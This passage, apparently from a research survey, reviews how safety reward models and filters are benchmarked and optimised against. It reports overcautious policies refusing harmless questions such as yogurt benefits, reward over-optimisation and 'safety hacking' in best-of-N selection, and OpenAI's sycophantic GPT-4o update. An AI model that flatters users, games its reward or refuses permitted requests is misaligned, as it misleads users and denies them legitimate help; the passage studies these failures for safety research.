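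Privacy was one such blind spot. The corpus includes 1,711 synthetic prompts written to contain personal data, but Llama Guard did not flag the category often enough, so the team added the missing label to all of them. Without that correction, some of these privacy examples would have trained the classifiers to treat personal data as safe, even though an inventory of the source datasets would have listed privacy as covered.

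### How reward-model benchmarks test safety

Reward-model benchmarks usually measure ranking accuracy. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing earns 25%. Guessing earned 50% on the older RewardBench, which had two answers per prompt.

Of the 1,865 prompts, 450 test safety. These come from CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset about when a language model should decline a request. Each has one answer that declines and three that comply. In a printed example, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring.

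Malik and colleagues removed four of CoCoNot's categories because people still disagree about what a model should do in them:

- subjective matters
- modality limitations, such as requests for images from a model that only writes text
- underspecified queries
- humanizing requests, which treat the model as if it had a life or feelings of its own

Leaving out modality limitations and underspecified queries matters little here, since they mostly aren't about harm. Leaving out subjective matters, such as political opinions, and humanizing requests matters more, since humanizing requests are the closest category in the taxonomy to emotional dependence. A benchmark that needs one right answer per prompt can reasonably avoid disputed answers, but its safety score then doesn't measure how a reward model handles disputed cases.

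The score also can't reveal false rejections, because refusing is the right choice in every safety item. All four toy reward models from the theory section would score 100% on items like these, including the one that ranks the library answer below the piracy guide. To tell the four models apart, a benchmark would need prompts where the best answer helps the user, or where a harmful answer opens with a refusal.

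The safety set includes prompts about copyright and personal data, but Malik and colleagues told the models that wrote the bad answers to make up the content, to avoid publishing real addresses or protected text. A reward model can get these items right by recognising that an answer looks like a leak or a copy. They don't test whether it would notice an actual chapter of a novel in an answer that doesn't say the text is copied.

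Malik and colleagues list 21 top-scoring models, some of which are general-purpose models acting as judges. These models score 88.1% to 96.9% on safety, but only 35.0% to 66.3% on following precise instructions. Each model gets only one safety score, which doesn't show which harms it misjudged. The best score, 96.9%, corresponds to 14 errors in 450, and all 14 could concern a single harm.

The team also trained its own reward models. Seven of them, built on different base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters but trained on the same combined preference data, scored between 79.8% and 89.8% on safety. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that the base model has a lasting effect on the reward model, although the training settings were not identical throughout. More data didn't always improve safety. For the reward model built on Qwen 7B Instruct, adding a second dataset lowered safety from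 83.6% to 79.8%, even though it raised the average over all six domains from 64.5 to 73.3.

The overall score can also predict training results poorly. In one run, a reward model with a benchmark average of 72.9 produced a policy that scored 54.5 on later tests, while one with an average of 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2. Only the lower-scoring reward model shared a lineage with the policy, which Malik and colleagues think explains the reversal.

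### The same answers in other words

Accuracy on fixed test items can also hide a reward model that is close to making mistakes. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence. It computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer in each pair wins, before and after altering the text in a way that should not affect which answer is better. If the better answer's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1, the ranking is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

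Write $M_i$ for the confidence on pair $i$ before the change and $M_i'$ for the confidence after it. The size of the effect is

$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(M_i - M_i')}{\text{standard deviation}(M_i - M_i')}.$$

A positive value means that the reward model became less sure of the right answer. To check whether a drop could be due to chance, the team randomly flipped the signs of the individual differences many times and counted how often the resulting effect was at least as large as the observed one.

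One study made ten changes to test pairs from RM-Bench and scored them with 26 reward models, including general-purpose language models used as scorers. Five changes altered the user's prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the answers by rewording them with synonyms, lengthening them, reformatting them or translating them. RM-Bench has sections on chat, maths and code, and two on safety, one where the model should help and one where it should refuse.

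Confidence held up well on maths and code, but many more reward models lost confidence on chat and both safety sections. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 was very steady on code but fragile on safety. On chat, translation significantly lowered confidence for 22 of the 26 reward models, and synonyms did so for 20. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that marked down frank explanations of hate speech, had an effect of 0.50 for translation and 0.35 for synonyms.

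The chat audit found a difference between two reward models that have nearly the same safety score on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 96.7% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 96.9%. In the audit, the first had effects of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, while the second had no significant drop under any of the ten changes. Because the audit results are for chat, they don't show that the second model is steadier on safety.

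Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, five from the steady end and five from the fragile end, once on clean chat data and once on altered data. GPT-5 did the judging, and the policies trained with the fragile reward models lost more from the alterations, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking reward models from the two ends tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample.

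The audit covers unseen harms only where the setting is new. Translating a test pair doesn't change its topic, so a reward model could pass every test and still be unable to recognize copyright violations. The tests give only indirect evidence about missing categories. If synonyms alone can weaken a reward model's preference, the model probably relies on particular words, and unfamiliar harms involve unfamiliar words.

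### One score for many harms

An obvious check would be to report a reward model's accuracy separately for each harm. The closest early attempt, by Harandizadeh and colleagues, compared scores rather than accuracy. It used 38,961 chats in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke an Anthropic model into bad behaviour. The published data include scores from Anthropic's preference model, a reward model for harmlessness.

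Crowdworkers had tagged only 742 of the chats by topic, so the team used clustering software to find 38 topics and assigned these by hand to the five broad groups of Do-Not-Answer. The software couldn't place 11,365 of the chats, or 29%. Two of the groups matched the human tags poorly, and the team dropped both. These were misinformation and harms from the conversation itself, which include emotional dependence.

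Of the three remaining groups, malicious uses had 12,397 chats, discrimination and hateful content had 9,907, and information hazards, such as giving out private data, had only 1,713. Among successful attacks, the reward model scored information hazards as less harmful than the other two.

This could be a blind spot caused by a lack of examples, or it could be correct, because telling someone a stranger's address may be less bad than much of what the other groups contain. Telling these explanations apart would require human judgements of how harmful each answer was, or pairs of answers within each group where people agree on the better one. The team also trained a model to imitate the scores and got the same ordering on Do-Not-Answer prompts, but that model would reproduce any blind spot in the scores.

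Stewart and colleagues studied how much information a single safety score loses, using HarmBench results for 81 language models (not scorers). If one general tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results, its strength in a model should be enough to predict which of the 398 items that model passes. On results held back from fitting, the best statistical model with one tendency gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a statistical model with a separate tendency for each of the seven harm categories.

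So one number loses information, though not necessarily about harm categories. A version with only three tendencies, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and copyright, predicted almost as well. Copyright is the only harm category with its own tendency in both versions, but in HarmBench it is also a distinct type of task, since every copyright item is a request to reproduce protected text. These results don't show whether the topic or the task sets it apart.

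A test can also omit copyright altogether. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a study of how safety training on some harms carries over to others in language models, used 240 HarmBench items and left out the copyright ones. Even the fully safety-trained models did badly on those, and the paper's explanation is that the training data probably lacked decent copyright examples. Copyright was also the category on which LEG got much worse when trained without examples of it. Copyright makes up 100 of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, so leaving it out removes a quarter of the benchmark and makes the harm rate lower than it would be on the full set.

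## Experiments that optimise against a flawed safety score

Benchmarks and audits test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Optimisation changes the answers, and the new ones tend to be ones the reward model overrates. To find out whether they are better, researchers need a second judgement, from people or from a model that was not used in the optimisation.

### A "gold" reward model in place of people

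Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The gold score was correct by definition, so they could measure exactly how wrong the proxy was.

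The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. One formula fitted the gold score for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the formula gives a gold score for any number of samples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 150 samples and has lost a third of its peak value by 60,000. The team chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then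 predicted the results of a 60,000-sample run well.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, while training on the same data four times didn't. That threshold applies to a reward model learning a general preference. For a single harm category, 1,000 comparisons may still be enough, because the model can also learn from related categories.

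A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it acted much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

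Random noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow bell curves, then raising the proxy score by one point raises expected quality by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. This fraction can be tiny but never negative, so true quality should never fall. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the kind of answer. They would depend on the kind of answer if, for example, a reward model systematically overrated an unseen harm.

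*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the reinforcement-learning formula on DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices between answers in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence, although a curve quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward model. The paper also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

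Both studies measured general answer quality rather than harm, and neither held out a harm category. They show that a proxy's errors can grow under optimisation, but not how much of that growth would involve harmful answers.

### How a good filter can still let harm through

Many systems combine a safety filter with a reward model. They sample N answers, discard those that the filter rejects and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when the filter is imperfect. They call it "safety hacking" whenever the returned answer passes the filter but is harmful. The term doesn't cover cases where the filter rejects every sample and the system returns nothing.

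This takes two errors. First, the filter has to accept a harmful answer, which the team calls contamination. Then the reward model has to score that answer above the accepted safe ones. The team calls it amplification when this happens more often than it would under random choice.

Take the question about watching films for free, and suppose that the policy writes the piracy guide with probability $\varepsilon$ and a safe answer otherwise. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the guide higher. The system then returns the guide whenever at least one of the N samples contains it. A single sample avoids the guide with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and all N independent samples avoid it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so

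$$P(\text{harmful answer returned}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the probability grows quickly:

| Samples (N) | Chance of returning the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The filter in this example judges 99% of the policy's answers correctly. The reward model's average error can also be tiny, because it only has to score the guide slightly above the other answers. With a better filter that lets through only one harmful answer in every 10,000 it accepts, the system needs about 46,000 samples, rather than about 460, before the chance of returning a harmful answer reaches 99%. But however small $\varepsilon$ is, that chance approaches certainty as N grows.

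In practice some safe answers will outscore some harmful ones. To handle this, Wachi and colleagues pick a score $t$ and look at how often answers exceed it. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and scored above $t$, and let $p_B$ be the same probability for a harmful sample. If no safe sample exceeds $t$ and at least one harmful sample does, the system must return a harmful answer. This gives a lower bound:

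$$P(\text{harmful}) \ \ge\ (1-p_A)^N-(1-p_A-p_B)^N.$$

Suppose 1% of samples are harmful answers that score above $t$, and 0.1% are safe answers that score above $t$. The highest-scoring of 100 samples then has at least a 57% chance of being harmful.

As N grows, the outcome depends on ever higher scores. The team proves that the risk approaches 100% if harmful answers dominate the extreme top of the score range, meaning that some rising threshold eventually has many harmful samples above it and almost no safe ones. Neither the filter's average accuracy nor the reward model's shows whether this condition holds.

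In one simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and a filter rejected the rest. The harmful answers had a lower true reward (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 samples, because the safe answers' higher true reward then determined which answer was returned. More sampling is therefore dangerous only when the reward model's errors favour the harmful answers.

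The same condition can hold for some questions and not others. If it holds for 2% of users' questions, the overall rate of harmful answers eventually reaches at least 2%, however well the system handles the rest. An unseen category of harm could produce this pattern because the filter has no labels for it, which makes contamination more likely, and the reward model may not score harmful answers lower. A developer who looks only at the overall rate might see a small, steady number and miss that nearly all the failures concern one topic.

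### Two reward models and the same answers

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful requests from three public collections, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used another 179 requests to set up the methods. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each request. The filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, accepted an answer if it rated the answer at least 95% likely to be safe. The first reward model was Beaver, which Dai and colleagues had trained for Safe RLHF. A separate classifier, released with HarmBench, labelled the returned answers as harmful or not.

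The team repeated the test with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the answers, filter decisions and harm labels the same. In another run they kept Beaver and replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma-2B, tuned to accept about the same share of answers. The last two columns of the table split the harmful selections at 256 samples by cause. These columns don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

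| Filter and reward model | Harmful, 1 sample (%) | Harmful, 256 samples (%) | No safe answer accepted (%) | Harmful answer outscored the safe ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With a single sample, the reward model doesn't affect which answer is returned, so the rate is the share of accepted answers that are harmful. With 256 samples, the filter almost always accepts at least one safe answer, so most of the remaining failures occur because a harmful answer received a higher reward than the safe ones.

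The two Llama Guard rows differ only in the reward model. Beaver's highest scores went disproportionately to harmful answers, and Skywork's went to safe ones. Over this range, more sampling therefore increased harm with Beaver and reduced it with Skywork, even though both systems used the same flawed filter. The Skywork result qualifies the picture from the gold-model experiments, but harm could still increase with more samples, because favourable scores at N = 256 don't guarantee favourable scores at larger N.

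Beaver probably favoured the harmful answers because Dai and colleagues trained this reward model only on helpfulness and left harm to their cost model, so it tends to score a full answer to a harmful request above a refusal. Wachi and colleagues measured the score distributions but didn't trace their cause. Skywork, by contrast, scored 96.7% on RewardBench 2's safety items, which suggests that it had learned to give many harmful answers lower scores.

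The experiment with Beaver therefore shows what happens when only the filter checks for harm. It is weaker evidence about a reward model that has learned to recognise most harms but not one category. For that category, though, the reward model may behave much like Beaver and choose the most complete answer.

The rate also rose by only 4.3 percentage points over 256 samples, whereas in the theoretical worst case it would approach certainty. The judge was itself a classifier, so a harmful answer that both it and Llama Guard missed would have counted as safe. The team calls the judge an operational criterion rather than ground truth. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers for safety and usefulness together, and the average grade fell as Beaver chose from more answers. No harm category was deliberately left out of the training of the filter or either reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure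 the extra risk from an unseen harm.

### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

One way to contain amplification is to stop the system from always picking the highest score. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which caps extreme rewards and then chooses at random among the accepted answers, giving the better ones more weight. An answer with capped reward $r$ gets a weight

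$$w=\max\left(0,\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how even the weights are and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Take four accepted answers with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let $\beta=1$. The cutoff is then 2/3, and the system chooses the answers with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Ordinary best-of-N would choose the last one every time.

The theorem behind the method compares the system with a random choice among accepted answers. Let $\kappa$ be the share of accepted answers that are harmful, and let $C$ measure how strongly the system concentrates on particular answers. $C$ is the average squared weight, which equals 1 for a random choice and grows as the system favours fewer answers. The chance of returning a harmful answer then satisfies

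$$\big|P(\text{harmful})-\kappa\big| \ \le\ \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 2$, the chance is at most about 11%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of samples, whereas in the earlier 1% example the chance reached 99% at 500 samples. The sampling method keeps $C$ below 1 plus the range of capped rewards divided by $\beta$.

The bound is often loose. In the simulation it is about 34%, but with $\beta = 1$ the method returned harmful answers only 1.5% to 2.4% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ makes the method behave more like best-of-N. At 8,192 samples, the rate of harmful answers was 4% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 15% with $\beta = 0.02$.

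The limit can't correct the filter's mistakes. If the filter accepts piracy guides and they make up half of the accepted answers, even a random choice returns one half the time. The method can't distinguish harmful accepted answers from the rest, and it may still select them more often if their rewards are high. The limit also restrains good reward models. With Skywork and 256 samples, the method returned harmful answers at a rate of 8.7%, against 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. A developer who doesn't know which way the reward model errs on a new harm would be giving up some safety if the model scores it correctly, in exchange for protection if it doesn't.

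The theory covers independent samples that go through one filter and one ranking. Some systems instead revise an answer several times, using the scores from earlier attempts as a guide. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this could amplify filter errors more, but they did not test it.

### Refusing to explain the benefits of yogurt

Optimisation can also exploit false rejections. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies to balance several goals according to weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Reward models scored answers on each goal. The harmlessness model was built on GPT-2 large and trained on Anthropic's released harmlessness comparisons. After training Llama-2-7B policies by several methods, the team rescored the policies' answers with reward models not used in training.

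When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions. The paper's example is "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores and the held-out model gave them low ones. Lee and colleagues say the problem affected every training method they compared, which suggests that the reward model caused it. They don't report how often the policies refused harmless questions, so the result doesn't show how common the failure is.

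A refusal to discuss yogurt can reasonably get a high harmlessness score, but an ordinary answer about calcium and protein is just as harmless, so scoring the refusal higher is an error. When helpfulness has little weight, even a modest bonus for refusing can determine what the policy learns. The training included a KL penalty, but that didn't prevent the refusals.

The training data plausibly explain this. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparisons used to train a reward model would have included far fewer ordinary questions than hostile ones. A calm question about yogurt involves no harm, but it is an unfamiliar input for such a model. The model would then reward refusal, which worked on hostile prompts, even where refusing makes no sense. Bai and colleagues' early policies had overreacted in a similar way.

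Another measurement by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. They checked how often the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked two answers in the same order. On BeaverTails, where most prompts invite harm, the rankings matched for 26.1% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. A full answer to a harmful request is more helpful but less harmless, which would explain the low agreement. But agreement was no higher, at 26.0%, on the Anthropic prompts, which include many harmless questions. If the harmlessness model could identify harmless questions, we would expect more agreement there. Other differences between the two sets of prompts could also affect the figure, so this evidence is only suggestive.

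Lee and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise on BeaverTails because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing them is correct, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. Asked "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", the policy with all the weight on harmlessness refused to answer. The policy with equal weights listed deer, turkey and other game, and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. Some people object to hunting, and animal abuse is one of the BeaverTails categories, but legal hunting is not an obvious case for refusal. A test that counts every refusal on BeaverTails as correct would miss such errors.

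The second scoring also showed that one policy had fitted its scorers too closely. The team compared its method with Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a policy to produce answers matching target reward values. The Rewards-in-Context policy did much worse under the held-out reward models than the policies trained by reinforcement learning. But held-out reward models can also be wrong. If the harmlessness scorers used for training and for checking both lacked a category of harm, their agreement would be little evidence of how the policy handled that category.

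### Three rounds of training with fresh data

Optimising an imperfect safety score can also work well. In Safe RLHF (2023), Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with little safety training. They repeatedly trained it against a helpfulness reward model and a cost model, and harmful answers nearly disappeared from their evaluation set.

To hold the average cost below a limit, the method in effect gives each answer a score of

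$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y),$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ sets the price of harm. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the sampling cutoff above.) If the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises. If it is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls. An answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2 is worth 1 point when $\lambda$ is 1, but −1 when $\lambda$ is 2.

This rule gives some protection against over-optimisation. Once the average answer is safe enough, the weight on harm drops and training pushes less hard to lower the cost score further. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse overall than the adjustable weight. They also tried replacing the cost model's score with the output of a plain safety classifier, much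 as a developer might use a guard model as a reward. This improved harmlessness far less than the cost model did, probably because the cost model had also learned which of two harmful answers was worse.

In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote three to six answers to every prompt, and crowdworkers labelled the answers for safety and ranked them for harmlessness and helpfulness. The team trained a new reward model and cost model on these judgements, then used both models to train the next policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest policy with new prompts and added some of the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

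| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model: pairs ranked correctly (%) | 74.5 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| Cost model: answers classified correctly (%) | 95.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 |

On the evaluation set, crowdworkers found 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the policy after the third round. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges rated the policy 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, so it did not become safer just by refusing. On the usual chess scale, those leads mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings also favoured the policy, by 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

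A cost model that put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order could still guide a policy towards much safer answers. This agrees with the theoretical result that many scoring errors do no damage during training. It also helped that more than half of the answers were harmful at the start, so training on even a rough score could produce large improvements.

Classification accuracy fell from 95.6% to about 85% after the first round, probably because the data was harder. The new prompts targeted the policy's weak points, and a safer policy writes fewer obviously harmful answers. A cost model frozen after the first round would have had to score these answers without training on them. Gao and colleagues froze their proxies in this way, which may be one reason their gold scores eventually fell.

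Dai and colleagues did not run three rounds of training against an unchanged cost model, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of fresh data from the benefits of longer training, the adjustable cost penalty or the attacks on the policy. The first round alone moved the policy's answers towards lower cost scores.

### Did any test fall outside the 14 categories?

The Safe RLHF evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the team had left out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. The last two groups may have included harms outside those categories, but the headline figure of 2.45% combines all three groups.

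A bigger problem is that crowdworkers judged safety by the same 14 categories, so a fifteenth kind of harm would also have counted as safe in the results. In the head-to-head comparisons, judges only had to say which answer was less harmful. They might have picked up an unlisted harm, but the reported ratings don't show how often this happened. The result is therefore strong evidence about the listed harms but little evidence about others.

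Fresh data might not fix an unlisted harm either. Suppose a lonely user asks for advice, and the policy warmly encourages them to rely on the chatbot instead of their friends. Emotional dependence isn't one of the 14 categories, so an annotator who follows the list marks the answer safe. Another annotator may still rank it as more harmful than an answer that suggests calling a friend. The cost model then learns to give the first answer a higher cost than the second, but with both below zero. If helpfulness judges prefer the warmer answer and the average cost is already under the limit, training can favour it. Each new round of data would add more answers like this that annotators had wrongly labelled safe.

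## What developers have reported from their own systems

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could also fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. This resembles the example of the lonely user, but on a larger scale, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

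### The reward change behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said less specifically that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

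A change in weights can reverse a ranking even if every scorer stays the same. Suppose a user plans to quit their job tomorrow to sell an untested invention. The primary signal puts a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the user-rating signal puts the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the frank answer leads by 1.25 points. With weights of 0.6 and 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.3. (These numbers are invented, since neither post gives the real weights.)

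OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Reinforcement learning produces new answers that no user has rated, so the company probably trained a reward model to predict the ratings.

### What the release tests measured

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

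According to OpenAI, none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harms by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the primary reward signal had apparently been limiting it. The failure therefore looks more like a known harm that came to count for less in the total reward than a harm the reward signals didn't cover.

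The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well on a test that uses their ratings. Lee and colleagues' held-out reward models have a similar limitation.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different change to its rewards. Its earlier models had learned to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

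The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. A safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, each between 0 and 1, combine into the reward

$$r = h\cdot s.$$

Helpfulness can be indirect, so a refusal that includes a reason and a safe alternative can earn a good score. On the film question, the library answer might get $s=1$ and $h=0.9$, for a reward of 0.9, while a flat refusal might get $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. If the piracy guide is correctly given $s=0$, its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

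This reward separates refusing from being harmless, which always coincided in the theory section's toy model. But it depends heavily on the safety score. If the safety scorer has learned nothing about piracy and gives the guide 0.95, and the guide's helpfulness score is 1, the guide gets the highest reward of the three answers.

The method also assumes that every safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written specification of what is unsafe, but an unseen harm may not fit any of these categories. One change OpenAI made to its specification for illicit behaviour could help. It replaced a rule against giving advice or instructions with a test of whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A scorer that learned this principle might apply it to a new kind of crime, but Yuan and colleagues didn't check that.

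### Results by harm category

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways.

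The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic in four categories: illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. A reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled pair, safe completions maintained or improved safety in most categories. The larger gains were on hateful prompts with malicious intent and on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) about illicit behaviour. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

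GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in all four categories. Across categories, its safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about 0.5 on a four-point scale. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

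People also compared the controlled pair on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the safe-completion model as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

These reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's safety rules, so they could object to a harm that the rules had missed. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, judged safety by the same 14 categories as the training data. But all the reviewers' prompts concerned illicit behaviour, which the training covered. Yuan and colleagues also measured the trained policies' answers rather than the reward model's accuracy, and they didn't test the effect of leaving out a harm category.

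### Two harms added to the tests

The GPT-5 launch in August 2025 partly tests whether better rewards for known categories of harm also reduce other harms. On 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance on AI and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for future models.

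OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October. Each score is the share of answers in which an automated grader found no breach of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI ran the new tests retrospectively on the earlier model, from August.

| Test category | 15 August model (%) | 3 October model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
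| Mental health (new) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Average of all 11 older categories | 81.0 | 86.4 |

The August model's two worst scores were in the two new categories. It did much better on self-harm, which is closely related to both, so good behaviour on one kind of distress doesn't seem to have carried over fully to the others. The model's training had included safe completions, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the low scores.

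But the gap probably overstates the difference, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made low starting scores inevitable. The older tests were also meant to be hard, but OpenAI had already had time to train against the failures they revealed. None of these error rates show how often the models fail in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

### How much did the answers improve?

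The size of the later improvement depends on who grades the answers. Between August and October, the share of answers that the automated grader marked as bad fell by 90% on mental health and 95% on emotional reliance. Clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found smaller reductions in undesired answers, 39% on mental health and 42% on emotional reliance.

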